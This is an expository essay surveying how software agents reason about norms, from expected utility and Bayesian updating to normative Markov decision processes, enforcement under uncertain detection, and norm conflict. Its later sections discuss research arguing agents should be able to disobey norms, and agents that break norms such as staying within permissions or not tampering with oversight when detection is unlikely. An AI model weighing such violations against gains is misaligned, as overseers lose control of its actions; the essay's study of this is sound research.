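# How autonomous software agents decide how to treat one another: norms, learning and negotiation under uncertainty

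## Agents, norms and rational choice: the background

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals, usually for a person or firm, called its principal. Many agents now meet agents that serve other principals. They compete and trade with one another, and they keep or break rules that their own programmers did not write. Research on how agents should decide when they interact draws on decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and on the study of norms. A norm is a community's rule that permits, forbids or requires certain behaviour, and that an agent can break.

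Suppose an agent has to buy a second-hand camera in an online market it has never used. Its principal would pay up to 300 euros, so 300 is the principal's reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still make the deal. The operator's posted rules require buyers to pay within 24 hours of a seller's acceptance and all money to go through the platform. Regular users also follow two unwritten rules. They leave a rating after delivery, and they do not reopen the price once a seller has accepted. A buyer who haggles after that point breaks no posted rule, but sellers stop answering. The agent knows almost nothing about the sellers. Some are people, some are other programs, and a few never ship anything.

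This market is a shared environment, where one agent's purchase or bid changes what is left for the rest. It is also an open system, where agents of unknown design come and go and no one has inspected their code or aims. Both facts make the camera buyer harder to design. The most direct approach would be to foresee every situation and write down a response to each. Kochenderfer (2015) notes in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that this can work for simple problems, but the designer has to supply a complete strategy. The same textbook describes the collision-avoidance system on large aircraft, which uses the range, bearing and altitude of the other aircraft to advise the pilot how fast to climb or descend. Even this system took engineers decades to get right, partly because sensors err and pilots vary so much in how they respond. A market is less orderly, since the people who program the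 sellers can revise their software whenever they learn how buyers behave.

The operator can take over only part of the burden. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a train company that installs a gate that opens only for a valid ticket. Making a violation impossible instead of punishing it is called regimentation. It suits prohibitions, but obligations are harder because no gate can make an autonomous buyer pay. The alternative is to attach consequences to not paying, so that the seller ships only after payment or never deals with that buyer again. The buyer weighs those consequences and may still decide not to pay, so much of the problem is left to the agent's own decision procedure.

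### Two meanings of "normative"

Decision theorists and norm researchers use the word "normative" differently. In *Decision Theory*, Hansson (1994) defines a normative decision theory as a theory of how to decide in order to be rational, and nothing more. Ethical and political norms lie outside the theory and must be settled before it is applied. A general who wants to win a war can use it to decide how to win, but not whether to fight. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines "normative" as "conforming to or based on norms", where the norms are those of a group. An agent that pays a week late because the late fee is smaller than the interest it earns meanwhile may be acting rationally, but it still violates the market's norms.

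The camera buyer needs both norms and rational choice. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2021) describes rules that set out what an agent must do and must not do, and leave everything else to its discretion. If forty cameras are on sale, the agent is permitted to buy any one of them, or none, and it needs probabilities and values to rank them. Rational choice is not enough by itself either. To work out whether paying late is worthwhile, the agent needs to know how sellers and the operator will react, and the market's norms are its best guide to that. It also needs a value for each outcome, which decision theory takes as given.

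Hansson gives an example that counts, at least in part, against treating norms as just more facts about consequences to include in an expected-value calculation. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will die with probability 0.9, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then has a 0.001 risk of dying. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the calculation favours sending the repairman. Hansson holds that a rational person may refuse, because it would be unfair to impose such a risk on one individual. A defender of the calculation can answer that unfairness is itself a bad outcome and should be included, but then someone has to put a number on it, and the verdict depends on that number. Designers of agents face a similar dispute when they choose whether a norm should limit the options or lower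 the value of some of them. Magnus Boman's decision module of the 1990s mainly limits options, while the later normative Markov decision process uses penalties.

### The tools, in small numbers

The rational standard itself fits in one line. Utility is a number that says how much an agent values an outcome, and the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, the maxim at the centre of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. For an option with n possible outcomes,

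EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each u its utility. Suppose a seller asks 200 euros for the camera. If it arrives, the principal gains 100, the difference between 300 and the price. If it never arrives, the principal loses 200. Walking away is worth 0. (Counting utility in euros is a simplification. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that an extra coin means less to a rich person than to a poor one.) With a 0.9 chance of delivery, buying is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. With an even chance it is worth −50. The break-even point is a delivery probability of two thirds.

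Hansson thinks the best argument for the maxim is that luck evens out over many similar decisions. This argument is therefore stronger for a firm whose agent makes ten thousand small purchases a year than for a person who will buy one camera. An agent can still use the maxim for that person, but this argument no longer justifies doing so.

The probabilities have to come from somewhere, and they should move when evidence comes in. An agent's belief, in the technical sense, is the set of probabilities it assigns to things it cannot observe directly. Bayes' rule says how to revise a belief in a proposition A after observing B:

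P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Suppose 80 per cent of the sellers in the market are honest and always deliver, while the rest are frauds and never do. The camera is then worth buying, with an expected utility of 40. Now the seller proposes a bank transfer outside the platform. If honest sellers do this one time in ten and frauds six times in ten, the probability that this seller is honest falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 0.4, and the expected utility of buying falls to −80. The proposal is informative only because the market has a rule against it. Where outside payment is normal, honest sellers would suggest it about as often as frauds, and the agent would learn little from it.

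A weak point is that the agent needs two figures, one in ten and six in ten, before it can learn anything from the message. Hansson reports that professional weather forecasters and bookmakers estimate probabilities well in their own fields, but that most other experts psychologists have tested are overconfident. A newcomer to a market has not had its estimates corrected daily, as a forecaster has.

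Ratings are a different sort of evidence. They count successes and failures, from which the agent estimates an unknown rate. The obvious estimate is the observed share, but it is unreliable when there are few data. In Kochenderfer's example, a week of aviation records contains no mid-air collisions, so the observed share would put the risk of collision at zero. The Beta distribution avoids this by spreading belief over all rates between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, act like counts of successes and failures that the agent has already seen. After m successes in n trials, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + m, β + n − m), with mean (α + m) / (α + β + n).

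Beta(1, 1) treats every rate as equally likely. From that starting point, a seller who has delivered on a single sale gets a mean of 2/3, the break-even point for the camera. Nine deliveries in ten give 10/12, or 0.83, and buying is then worth 50. An agent that already thinks well of the market might start from Beta(8, 2), which gives 0.82 after one delivered sale. The decision therefore depends on the starting point when the record is short, but after 90 deliveries in 100 both agents arrive at 0.89. The same arithmetic applies to norms. An agent that starts from Beta(1, 1) and has seen three of ten late payments punished can put the detection probability, the chance that someone notices and sanctions a given violation, at 4/12, or one third.

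All this concerns a single choice. For choices that follow one another the standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which goes back to work in the 1950s by the mathematician Richard Bellman, among others. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in *Exact Solution Methods*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s.
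- R(s, a) is the expected reward for that action.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The "Markov" part is the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the value of a state under the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

U*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) U*(s′) ], with the sum running over all next states s′.

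In words, the value of a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that the agent can get. Suppose the camera costs 200 today from a seller the agent trusts, so buying yields 100. If the agent waits a day, the price falls to 150 with probability 0.3, stays the same with probability 0.5, and with probability 0.2 another buyer takes the camera. At 150, buying yields 150. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) = 85.5, so the agent should buy. If the three probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, waiting is worth about 111, so the agent should wait. The value of today's state appears on both sides of the equation because the agent may be in the same state tomorrow. The usual algorithm, value iteration, therefore starts from any guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

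An MDP assumes that the agent can see the state, but an agent cannot directly observe a seller's honesty. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds imperfect signals. The agent keeps a belief over the possible states, updates it by Bayes' rule after each signal, and chooses its action based on that belief. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the techniques for solving such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP also lets the agent work out how much information is worth. Asking the seller for a photograph of the serial number takes a day and earns nothing, yet it can be the best move because the answer may shift the belief across the two-thirds threshold.

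Neither model properly represents other agents. In the waiting example, the rival buyer is a fixed probability of 0.2, much like the chance of rain. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this view solipsistic and proposed the Markov game, in which several agents act at once, their joint action changes the state, and each collects its own reward. Littman studied two players with exactly opposed interests and gave a simple game in which the optimal policy is to randomise. Hu's *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (1998) drops the assumption of opposed interests, which doesn't fit trade because both sides can gain. If the seller would accept 120 for the camera, any price between 120 and 300 leaves both better off. Other agents also make learning harder. Srinivasa and Deshmukh note that when agents in a shared space each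 learn separately, they overfit, meaning that they adapt to one another's current behaviour and do poorly when it changes. Interactive POMDPs also give the agent beliefs about what the other agents believe.

### From internet agents to language models

Agents became a way of building software in the 1990s, when most programmers thought in terms of objects, bundles of data and procedures that run whenever another part of the program calls on them. Srinivasa and Deshmukh quote a slogan from those years: "Objects do it for free, agents do it for money." An agent can refuse a request, so it needs some basis for deciding when to do so. Some researchers looked for that basis in rational choice and game theory, others in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, and others in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In 1993, as Boella and colleagues recount, John-Jules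 Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained that specifications of computer systems ruled out illegal behaviour and so did not specify what should happen when it occurred anyway.

Norm research became a named field in the following decade. Boella and colleagues organised a symposium in April 2005, and their introduction to the papers defines a normative multi-agent system as a set of agents and one or more systems of norms. The norms are explicitly represented, each agent can decide whether to follow them, and the normative system specifies how, and how far, the agents may change them. The definition assumes nothing about how the agents work internally, which suits an open system. The requirement for explicit representation is awkward, because the habit of not reopening a price has no such representation in the camera market until some agent works it out. Seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany followed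 in 2007, 2009 and 2012, and the volume by Andrighetto and colleagues that came out of the last one accommodates such habits better. It separates norms that an authority issues from norms that rest on mutual belief about how to handle a situation. It also offers three definitions of the field's subject and states that complete consensus on what a norm is cannot be reached.

Most of this work relied on people translating norms into logic by hand, which limited it to simplified environments. Agents that use a large language model to make their choices can read posted rules as written, and they have learned many human customs in training. Their use has called older definitions of a norm into question. Researchers used to count a norm as established once a set share of the population, from 35 to 100 per cent depending on the study, had adopted a behaviour through a mechanism the researchers had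 specified, such as learning or punishment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that this assumes the experimenter designed how the agents work. With language models, the experimenter may not know the mechanism. The paper proposes looking for norms in the group's observable behaviour first and investigating the mechanism afterwards.

### What a norm-capable agent has to do

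Designers have wanted agents to have much the same abilities throughout these changes. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) lists four: recognising new norms, recognising which actions they affect, reasoning about them, and deciding whether to comply.

Suppose the camera buyer has agreed on 200 euros and an hour later finds the same model for 150. It has to know that acceptance starts a 24-hour deadline, which it can read, and that regular users regard a settled price as final, which it can only infer from their behaviour. It has to recognise that these norms apply to letting the deadline pass and asking for a discount, but not to looking at other listings. It also has to reason about them, for instance by asking whether the rules allow a cancellation, what happens to buyers who default, and whether its duty to the principal conflicts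 with the norms. Then it must choose between saving 50 euros and keeping its standing with the sellers. Only this last step is a calculation of the kind set out above, and it can be badly wrong if the agent has misread the norm.

Tests of language models have so far measured how well they understand norms more than how they act on them. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models thirty short stories about everyday norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering, as both text and comic strips. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL answered more than 96 per cent of the questions about the written stories correctly. The models did worse on the comic strips, and all five had difficulty with the more complex norms. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are probably a lower bound. The test's design is a more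 lasting limitation, because its eight questions covered what the norm was, whom it bound, whether someone had broken it and how bystanders reacted, but not what the model itself would do. The norms were also common in every model's training data, so the test does not show how a model would handle unfamiliar ones, such as the habits of a market it has never used.

Yan and colleagues add three more abilities for agents that enforce norms on one another: telling compliance from violation, choosing a fitting sanction, and applying it. A sanction is a response to a violation that makes the violator worse off or marks the act as wrong. The sellers who stop answering a buyer who has reopened a price are applying a sanction, whether or not anyone designed them to.

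## Building norms into an agent's choices, as limits or as penalties

Suppose a seller whom the camera buyer already trusts offers to drop the price from 200 euros to 150 if the money comes by bank transfer, outside the platform. The agent knows that the operator forbids this. It can strike the transfer off its list of options and pick the best of what remains, in which case it never weighs the 50 euros against anything. Or it can leave the transfer on the list, subtract what it expects to lose if the operator finds out, and compare. An agent that treats norms as limits maximises expected utility over the permitted actions only. An agent that treats them as penalties considers every action a and maximises

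EU(a) − D(a) × penalty(a),

where D(a) is the detection probability and the penalty is zero for actions that break no norm.

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, call a norm a hard constraint if the agent has no choice but to follow it, and a soft constraint if the agent may break it and take the consequences. Hard constraints amount to regimentation. Soft constraints need enforcement, which means detecting and punishing violations, or rewarding compliance. Regimentation takes away much of an agent's autonomy, and a self-interested agent may be unwilling or unable to do what the norm requires.

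### Limits: Boman's decision module

Magnus Boman, a computer scientist in Stockholm, worked out a version of the limit in the second half of the 1990s for what Boman called "supersoft" agents. These are programs that can reason with vague information. An ordinary expected-utility calculation needs an exact chance of delivery, whereas a supersoft agent can make do with a range. Its decisions go through these steps:

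1. The agent describes its options to a separate decision module and gives vague probabilities and utilities for their outcomes.
2. The module evaluates the options. The community's norms act as global constraints on the evaluation, so the module never suggests an action that breaks one, to any agent.
3. Further constraints can come from the individual agent, such as a ban on any purchase that might lose more than 250 euros.
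4. The module returns its advice and the agent acts on it.

If the camera costs 200 euros and the probability p of delivery is between 0.7 and 0.95, buying it is worth 300p − 200, which is between 10 and 85. Buying is therefore better than walking away throughout that range. If the agent can only narrow p to between 0.5 and 0.9, the value runs from −50 to 70, and the module needs another rule, such as comparing worst cases, before it can advise. Paying 150 outside the platform is worth 50 more at every value of p, but the module still does not suggest it.

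Boman wanted this to work in real time. The agent can interrupt the module's algorithm at any moment and take the best answer so far, and the answer improves more slowly the longer the algorithm runs.

The guarantee covers only the module's advice, however, and Boman assumed that agents follow that advice. This is reasonable when one organisation builds all the agents, but in an open system a buying agent of unknown design can act without consulting the module.

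In *Artificial Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Intelligent Buildings*, Boman, Davidsson and Younes (2013) describe the nearest thing to a field test, work from the late 1990s at Villa Wega, a three-storey research laboratory in Ronneby, Sweden, where their group was putting the lamps and radiators under the control of software agents. Each room had an agent that tried to save energy, and each person had an agent that held their temperature preferences. Before a meeting, the personal agents negotiated a temperature, and the room agent then had to warm the room from 16°C, its temperature when empty. It was uncertain how cold the day would be and whether everyone with the meeting in their calendar would turn up.

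The room agent passed such problems to a "pronouncer", an authority outside the agents that evaluates a decision problem and returns an action, normally the one with the highest expected utility. Keeping this function outside the agents made them smaller, which mattered on the building's limited hardware, but each query took longer. The test problem had four possible actions, five levels of outside temperature and three results for the room (too warm, right or too cold). The group set up and evaluated it 10,000 times with each of three decision-analysis tools on a 167 MHz workstation, and the slowest tool took 7.31 milliseconds on average. This result was a useful response to the many researchers who opposed real-time decision support for artificial agents.

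The pronouncer could have filtered its advice by norms, but the test problem contained none, so the test did not cover this ability. The test also used exact values, which Boman and colleagues called "awkward and unrealistic in many situations", and they left vague values for later. They mention energy savings of up to 40 per cent, but these came from earlier simulations with hard-coded action patterns. The designers wrote templates of decision problems for the situations they could foresee, and the agents only filled in the numbers.

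*Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* formalizes norms as limits on an agent's choices. Each norm pairs a ground, which describes an agent's circumstances, with a consequence, which specifies what the agent may, must or must not bring about. The norms divide the possible next states into permissible and non-permissible ones, and the agent takes the action that leads to the permissible state it most prefers. In the paper's example, a team of robots collects nuclear waste on a grid, each with a protected zone of nine squares around it. If two zones do not overlap, neither robot may make a move that would cause them to share two or three squares. If a second robot stands three squares directly north of the first, a step north would make their zones share three squares, so the first robot goes elsewhere, no matter how much waste lies to the north.

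Even this toy system needs eight norms to govern how two robots may approach each other, and the paper acknowledges that their combined meaning is hard to understand. A designer limiting a trading agent in the same way must cover far more situations.

A limit also works only on what the system controls. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that a building's control system can refuse to execute a command that breaks a norm, but it cannot rule out a physical state that breaks one. If the norm caps a room at 24°C, the system can reject every command to heat it further, but a heatwave can still take the room to 27°C. Someone still has to detect violations of norms about states and respond to them.

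### Penalties: the normative Markov decision process

Enforcement starts from the expectation that agents will sometimes break norms. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, define a norm for this purpose as a tuple ⟨δ, G, φ, ψ, ρ⟩:

- δ is the modality, either obligation or prohibition.
- G is the set of roles to which the norm applies.
- φ is the activation condition, which must hold for the norm to be in force.
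- ψ is the normative condition, the state of affairs that the norm requires or forbids.
- ρ is the penalty for a violation, which may vary with the state.

An agent violates an obligation when the activation condition φ holds but the normative condition ψ does not, and it violates a prohibition when both hold. The camera market's payment rule is an obligation on buyers. Its activation condition is that 24 hours have passed since the seller accepted, its normative condition is that the buyer has paid, and its penalty might be a fee of 20 euros.

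A normative MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, N, D⟩. S, A, T and R are the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP, except that the reward here depends only on the state. N is the set of norms, and D assigns each norm the probability that the organisation in charge detects a violation of it. The organisation controls D by deciding how much effort to put into detection. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on norm-aware agents had implicitly set D to 1.

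The agent also needs a way to work out what being caught would do to its future. Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski (2010), in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, solved this by copying the model. The agent begins with an MDP that contains no norms. For each norm it is willing to consider breaking, it makes a copy of that MDP and alters the copy to represent life after the sanction, where some actions may be missing and others may lead to different results. It then redirects the forbidden action. Where the action used to lead from s₀ to s₁ with probability T(s₀, a, s₁), it now leads

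- to s₁ in the altered copy with probability P × T(s₀, a, s₁), if someone detects the violation;
- to s₁ in the original with probability (1 − P) × T(s₀, a, s₁), if no one does.

In the bank transfer example, suppose the camera has a 0.9 probability of arriving however the buyer pays, and the operator has a 0.3 probability of detecting an outside payment and suspending the buyer's account. Paying by transfer then has four possible outcomes. The buyer gets the camera and keeps the account with probability 0.63, gets only the camera with probability 0.27, keeps only the account with probability 0.07, and ends up with neither with probability 0.03. The violation saves 50 euros. If continued access to the market is worth 200 euros to the principal, the expected loss from suspension is 0.3 × 200 = 60 euros, so the agent pays through the platform. At a detection probability of 0.2, the expected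 loss is 40 euros, so it pays by bank transfer. If the principal will never buy anything there again, access is worth almost nothing, and the threat of suspension hardly deters the agent.

In the architecture of Fagundes and colleagues, a norm matters to the agent only through its effect on expected utility, unless the agent chooses to treat it as a limit that it will not consider breaking. If that norm is a prohibition, the agent deletes the forbidden action from its options, and if it is an obligation, the agent deletes every action except the required one.

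Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) named the normative MDP and used it to help an agent decide which contracts to sign. An electronic contract is a set of norms with sanctions attached, so an agent can add a draft contract to its model before committing to it. An algorithm identifies the states that violate a clause. The agent then computes a policy, along with the contract's expected utility and the risk of violating a clause under that policy. Their summary, *Representing and Evaluating Electronic Contracts with Normative Markov Decision Processes* (2012), divides a sanction into a penalty, which lowers the agent's utility, and an enforced transition, which moves the agent out of the violating state or restricts what it can do next. Their case study simulates an aerospace aftermarket in which an engine manufacturer evaluates sets of contracts with airlines and parts suppliers.

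It makes sense to evaluate contracts in sets, because a manufacturer's ability to keep its promise to an airline depends on its supplier. In an invented example, an airline pays 100 for a repair and may charge 80 if the engine comes back late. One supplier sells the part for 50 and delivers on time in 95 per cent of cases, while another asks 40 but delivers on time in only 80 per cent. The manufacturer expects 100 − 50 − 0.05 × 80 = 46 with the more expensive supplier and 100 − 40 − 0.2 × 80 = 44 with the cheaper one. If the airline claims the charge only half the time, the figures become 48 and 52, so the manufacturer does best by using the cheaper supplier and being late one time in five. The separate risk figure is useful because a manufacturer that looked only at expected utility would not notice how often it would be late. Neither expected utility nor the risk figure includes the effect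 of delays on the manufacturer's reputation, which Fagundes and colleagues left to future work.

### When the agent is wrong about enforcement

In all these examples the agent knows how likely it is to be caught. Meneguzzi and colleagues asked what happens when it does not. Their Parking World is a grid of five by five cells. The agent starts in one corner and receives 1 for reaching the opposite corner and −0.04 for visiting an ordinary cell. The central cell is a no-parking zone. Stopping there pays 0.5 if the violation goes unseen and −1 if the organisation detects it. Treated as a single choice, illegal parking has the expected value

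0.5 × (1 − D) − 1 × D = 0.5 − 1.5D.

Parking is worth the same as an ordinary cell, −0.04, when D = 0.36. The agent does better by parking than by going elsewhere only when D is below that value. At D = 0.5, parking is worth −0.25.

In the experiment, Meneguzzi and colleagues had eleven agents each learn the best policy for a different detection probability, from 0 for Agent 1 to 1 for Agent 11 in steps of 0.1. They then put all the agents in a world where the true probability was 0.5. Agents 1 to 5, which underestimated enforcement, got less from the no-parking cell than they expected. By the formula, Agent 1 expects 0.5 there but gets −0.25 on average. Agents 7 to 11, which overestimated enforcement, received exactly what they expected.

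An agent that underestimates D parks illegally, is sanctioned more often than it expected, and so has a reason to raise its estimate. Under the counting method from the previous section, an agent might start from Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.1, in the world where D is 0.5. After ten illegal stops and five sanctions, its estimate is 6/20, or 0.3, and it keeps parking. After twenty stops and ten sanctions, its estimate is 11/30, or just under 0.37, and it stops parking illegally. It then also stops learning, so its estimate stays well below 0.5.

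An agent that overestimates D never parks, so it never discovers how often parking goes unpunished, and everything it experiences is consistent with its belief. On the single-choice arithmetic, this mistake lowers its earnings only when the true D is below 0.36. If D is really 0.2, parking is worth 0.2, and an agent that believes D is 0.5 gives up 0.24 each time it takes an ordinary cell instead. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that such agents could have earned more by exploiting the lax enforcement, but by the same arithmetic this is not true at D = 0.5, where parking is worse than taking an ordinary cell for every agent. An agent could correct its overestimate by parking occasionally as an experiment, or by watching what happens to others who park.

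Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that the organisation can exploit this by enforcing a norm strictly when an agent first arrives and learns fast, then relaxing enforcement once the agent's estimate has settled. The agent keeps behaving as if enforcement were strict, and the organisation saves money. For example, a marketplace could check every payment in a new buyer's first month and very few after that. This would presumably work less well on agents that keep experimenting or share what they learn with each other.

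Detecting violations is expensive, so saving money matters. *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, 2014) simulated agents travelling for a million time steps along lanes that each had an obligatory direction. The agents knew the detection probability but could not see one another, so a violator could obstruct the others. The authority collected fines and paid for monitoring and for each sanction. With ten agents, it made a profit at detection probabilities up to about 0.09, and its profit was largest at 0.03. Fagundes and colleagues warn that, with detection this low, coordination problems may become so common that the norms no longer serve their purpose. An authority funded by fines therefore has a reason to tolerate more violations than is safe for the agents.

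Agents that run on language models can do some of the monitoring themselves. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents receive their norms in plain language in their prompts, compete for a limited total reward, and can report one another. The simplest mechanism removes any agent that another reports, so the penalty is the loss of all future rewards, which shrinks as fewer steps remain. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and has an even chance of being reported for a violation that would gain it 4. The expected loss is 10 with twenty steps left but only 3 with six steps left, at which point the violation is worthwhile. Agents would also gain from reporting innocent competitors, and the study goes on to examine more robust mechanisms.

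### Norms that conflict

Limits are a problem when two norms cannot both be met. For example, an operator might require buyers to confirm receipt within 24 hours but forbid them to confirm before a technician has inspected the goods. If the technician cannot come for two days, an agent that treats both norms as limits has no permitted action left when the deadline arrives, while one that treats them as penalties breaks the norm with the smaller penalty.

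Some older agent designs handled conflict by ranking. In an architecture called BOID, as Shams and colleagues describe it, a "social" agent puts its obligations before its desires and a "selfish" agent does the reverse. Another, NoA, avoids the problem by giving its agents no goals of their own, so that nothing competes with the norms. Shams and colleagues thought that an agent is sometimes better off breaking a norm, if following it would block an important goal or a more important norm. They built a planner that considers compliant and non-compliant plans together and scores each one:

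utility of a plan = total value of the goals it achieves − total cost of the norms it violates.

One example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, water and medicine. Organising a survivors' camp is worth 18 and requires a secured area and a shelter. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5 for each violation. Another obliges the agent to stop distributing water within two time units of detecting poison in it, with a penalty of 10.

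The planner finds three plans. One runs only the hospital and scores 25. Another achieves both goals but breaks the shelter norm twice, and scores 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33. The best achieves both goals without violations and scores 43. Many earlier systems chose from a library of ready-made plans, which might have contained only the first two. This planner generates its own plans, with actions that take time and can overlap, so it can find a schedule that satisfies both a goal and a norm that seemed to conflict. Shams and colleagues proved that their program finds all the valid plans and no invalid ones. However, it is a proof of concept for a single agent, and it applies the full penalty for every violation, as if detection were certain.

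The agent's behavior also depends heavily on the penalties the designer sets. Without the compliant plan, the agent would break the shelter norm twice, because the camp is worth 18 and each violation carries a penalty of only 5. Any penalty above 9 would have prevented this. More worryingly, if the hospital could run only on the poisoned supply and no better plan existed, the planner would keep the water flowing, since 25 − 10 is still 15. A designer could raise that penalty to 30, but only after thinking of the case. Another problem is that the planner counts a goal as achieved if its requirements all hold at a single moment, so the hospital goal still earns 25 even if the water stops an instant later.

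### Whether agents should be able to disobey

Shams and colleagues allow violations because breaking a norm sometimes raises utility. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, defend violations on broader grounds. They define disobedience as intentionally breaking a norm, and argue that an intelligent agent should be capable of it. Nobody can write constraints that fit every situation, except in a small, controlled environment, so breaking the rule will sometimes be the responsible choice. A robot guide dog whose owner says "forward" at a green light should refuse if a car is running the red. Slavkovik and colleagues also worry that institutions moving online may be tempted to replace their norms with constraints, because it is easier to constrain people there than in the street. Doing so can infringe basic rights and make society less safe.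 It also removes a source of information, because disobedience can be a sign that a norm no longer serves its purpose.

They distinguish four types, each of which calls for a different response from the institution.

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
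| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Waive the sanction but keep the violation on record |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images to promote breast-cancer checks, and accept the ban | Sanction, and log the protest as a reason to review the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter | Sanction, and leave the case out of any review of the norm |

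A bare normative MDP treats the two speeding taxis alike unless someone has written the emergency into the norm or the rewards. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore propose that the agent compare its options in pairs and keep two totals for each comparison. The justifying weight JW(a ∥ b) measures how strongly the agent's reasons support choosing a over b, and the requiring weight RW(a ∥ b) measures how strongly they count against choosing b. Option a is acceptable against b if JW(a ∥ b) ≥ RW(b ∥ a), and decisive against b if RW(a ∥ b) > JW(b ∥ a).

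In the example, an activist agent compares open protest with obedience. Protest is acceptable because its justifying weight of 8 exceeds obedience's requiring weight of 3. It is also decisive because its requiring weight of 5 exceeds obedience's justifying weight of 4. Keeping two totals for each option separates what an agent may do from what it has to do, which a single utility figure cannot express. The numbers are still arbitrary, however. If obedience had a justifying weight of 5, protest would be acceptable but not decisive, and the method gives no way to decide whether 4 or 5 is right.

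Slavkovik and colleagues ran no experiment because they thought they would learn no more from a toy implementation than from analysis. I expect the sorting of cases to fail first in practice, since it relies on the reasons that agents give.

An institution accepts a justification if it is relevant, fits the agent's account and does not contradict reliable evidence. A taxi that speeds for profit but claims to be carrying a sick passenger meets that standard unless somebody checks the passenger.

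Refusing a person's request raises different problems from breaking a norm. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) points out that norms rest on values or reasons and come with monitoring and sanctions, while a user need not justify a request and has few sanctions to apply. The camera buyer may face both at once if its principal tells it to accept the bank transfer. According to the paper, a responsible machine has to decide when to consider refusing, how to justify the refusal, and when to let the user override it.

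In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue against leaving everything to the agent's judgement, because an agent deterred only by a penalty can accept the penalty and break the norm. That is tolerable for speed limits, since societies already accept that a driver in a hurry may risk a fine. But if an agent negotiating by email has a duty to keep its messages confidential, closing the deal is no reason at all to disclose them. Baum and colleagues put several other norms in the same class, including staying within granted permissions, not tampering with oversight, and not deleting data or transferring funds without the required approval.

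Raising the penalty does not change this. If the fine in the Parking World is 10 instead of 1, illegal parking stops being worthwhile at a detection probability of about 0.05. But if parking illegally without being detected is worth 50 instead of 0.5, that threshold rises to 0.83. Certain detection would still deter the agent, because a driver who is caught loses the gain. A buyer who pays a week late, however, keeps the interest even when detection is certain, and in such cases a large enough gain outweighs any fixed fine.

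For norms of this class, Baum and colleagues want the violating action removed from the agent's options. They are closer to Slavkovik and colleagues than this suggests, because they accept that a duty of confidence may give way to another norm. An agent that learns from an email that somebody is in danger may be right to pass it on, but an access control that blocks forwarding would block that too. Ranking norms strictly above goals would stop the deal from outweighing the duty, but Baum and colleagues object that it also fixes in advance which considerations take priority, whatever the context. One solution is to stop the agent from forwarding anything by itself and let a person approve exceptions, which works if the person answers in time.

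Combining limits and penalties is therefore easier to defend than using either alone. Limits suit the few actions that designers can specify in advance and that no gain to the agent should justify. Penalties suit norms that people already trade off against other things. Fagundes and colleagues' 2010 design used both, but it let the agent choose which norms to treat as limits. For confidentiality or oversight, someone else would have to make that choice. In the camera market, the operator could block transfers from the agent's bank account to anyone but the platform, and could charge a fee for late payment. It could not set a limit or a penalty for reopening a settled price, because the norm against doing so is unwritten and the agent would first have to infer it from how others behave.

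## Predicting other agents, few or many

To work out an unwritten rule from how others behave, the camera buyer must be able to predict them. The crudest way is to give each of them a fixed probability, like the 0.2 for the rival buyer in the earlier waiting example. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) calls this treating the other agent as noise and sets out the most thorough alternative.

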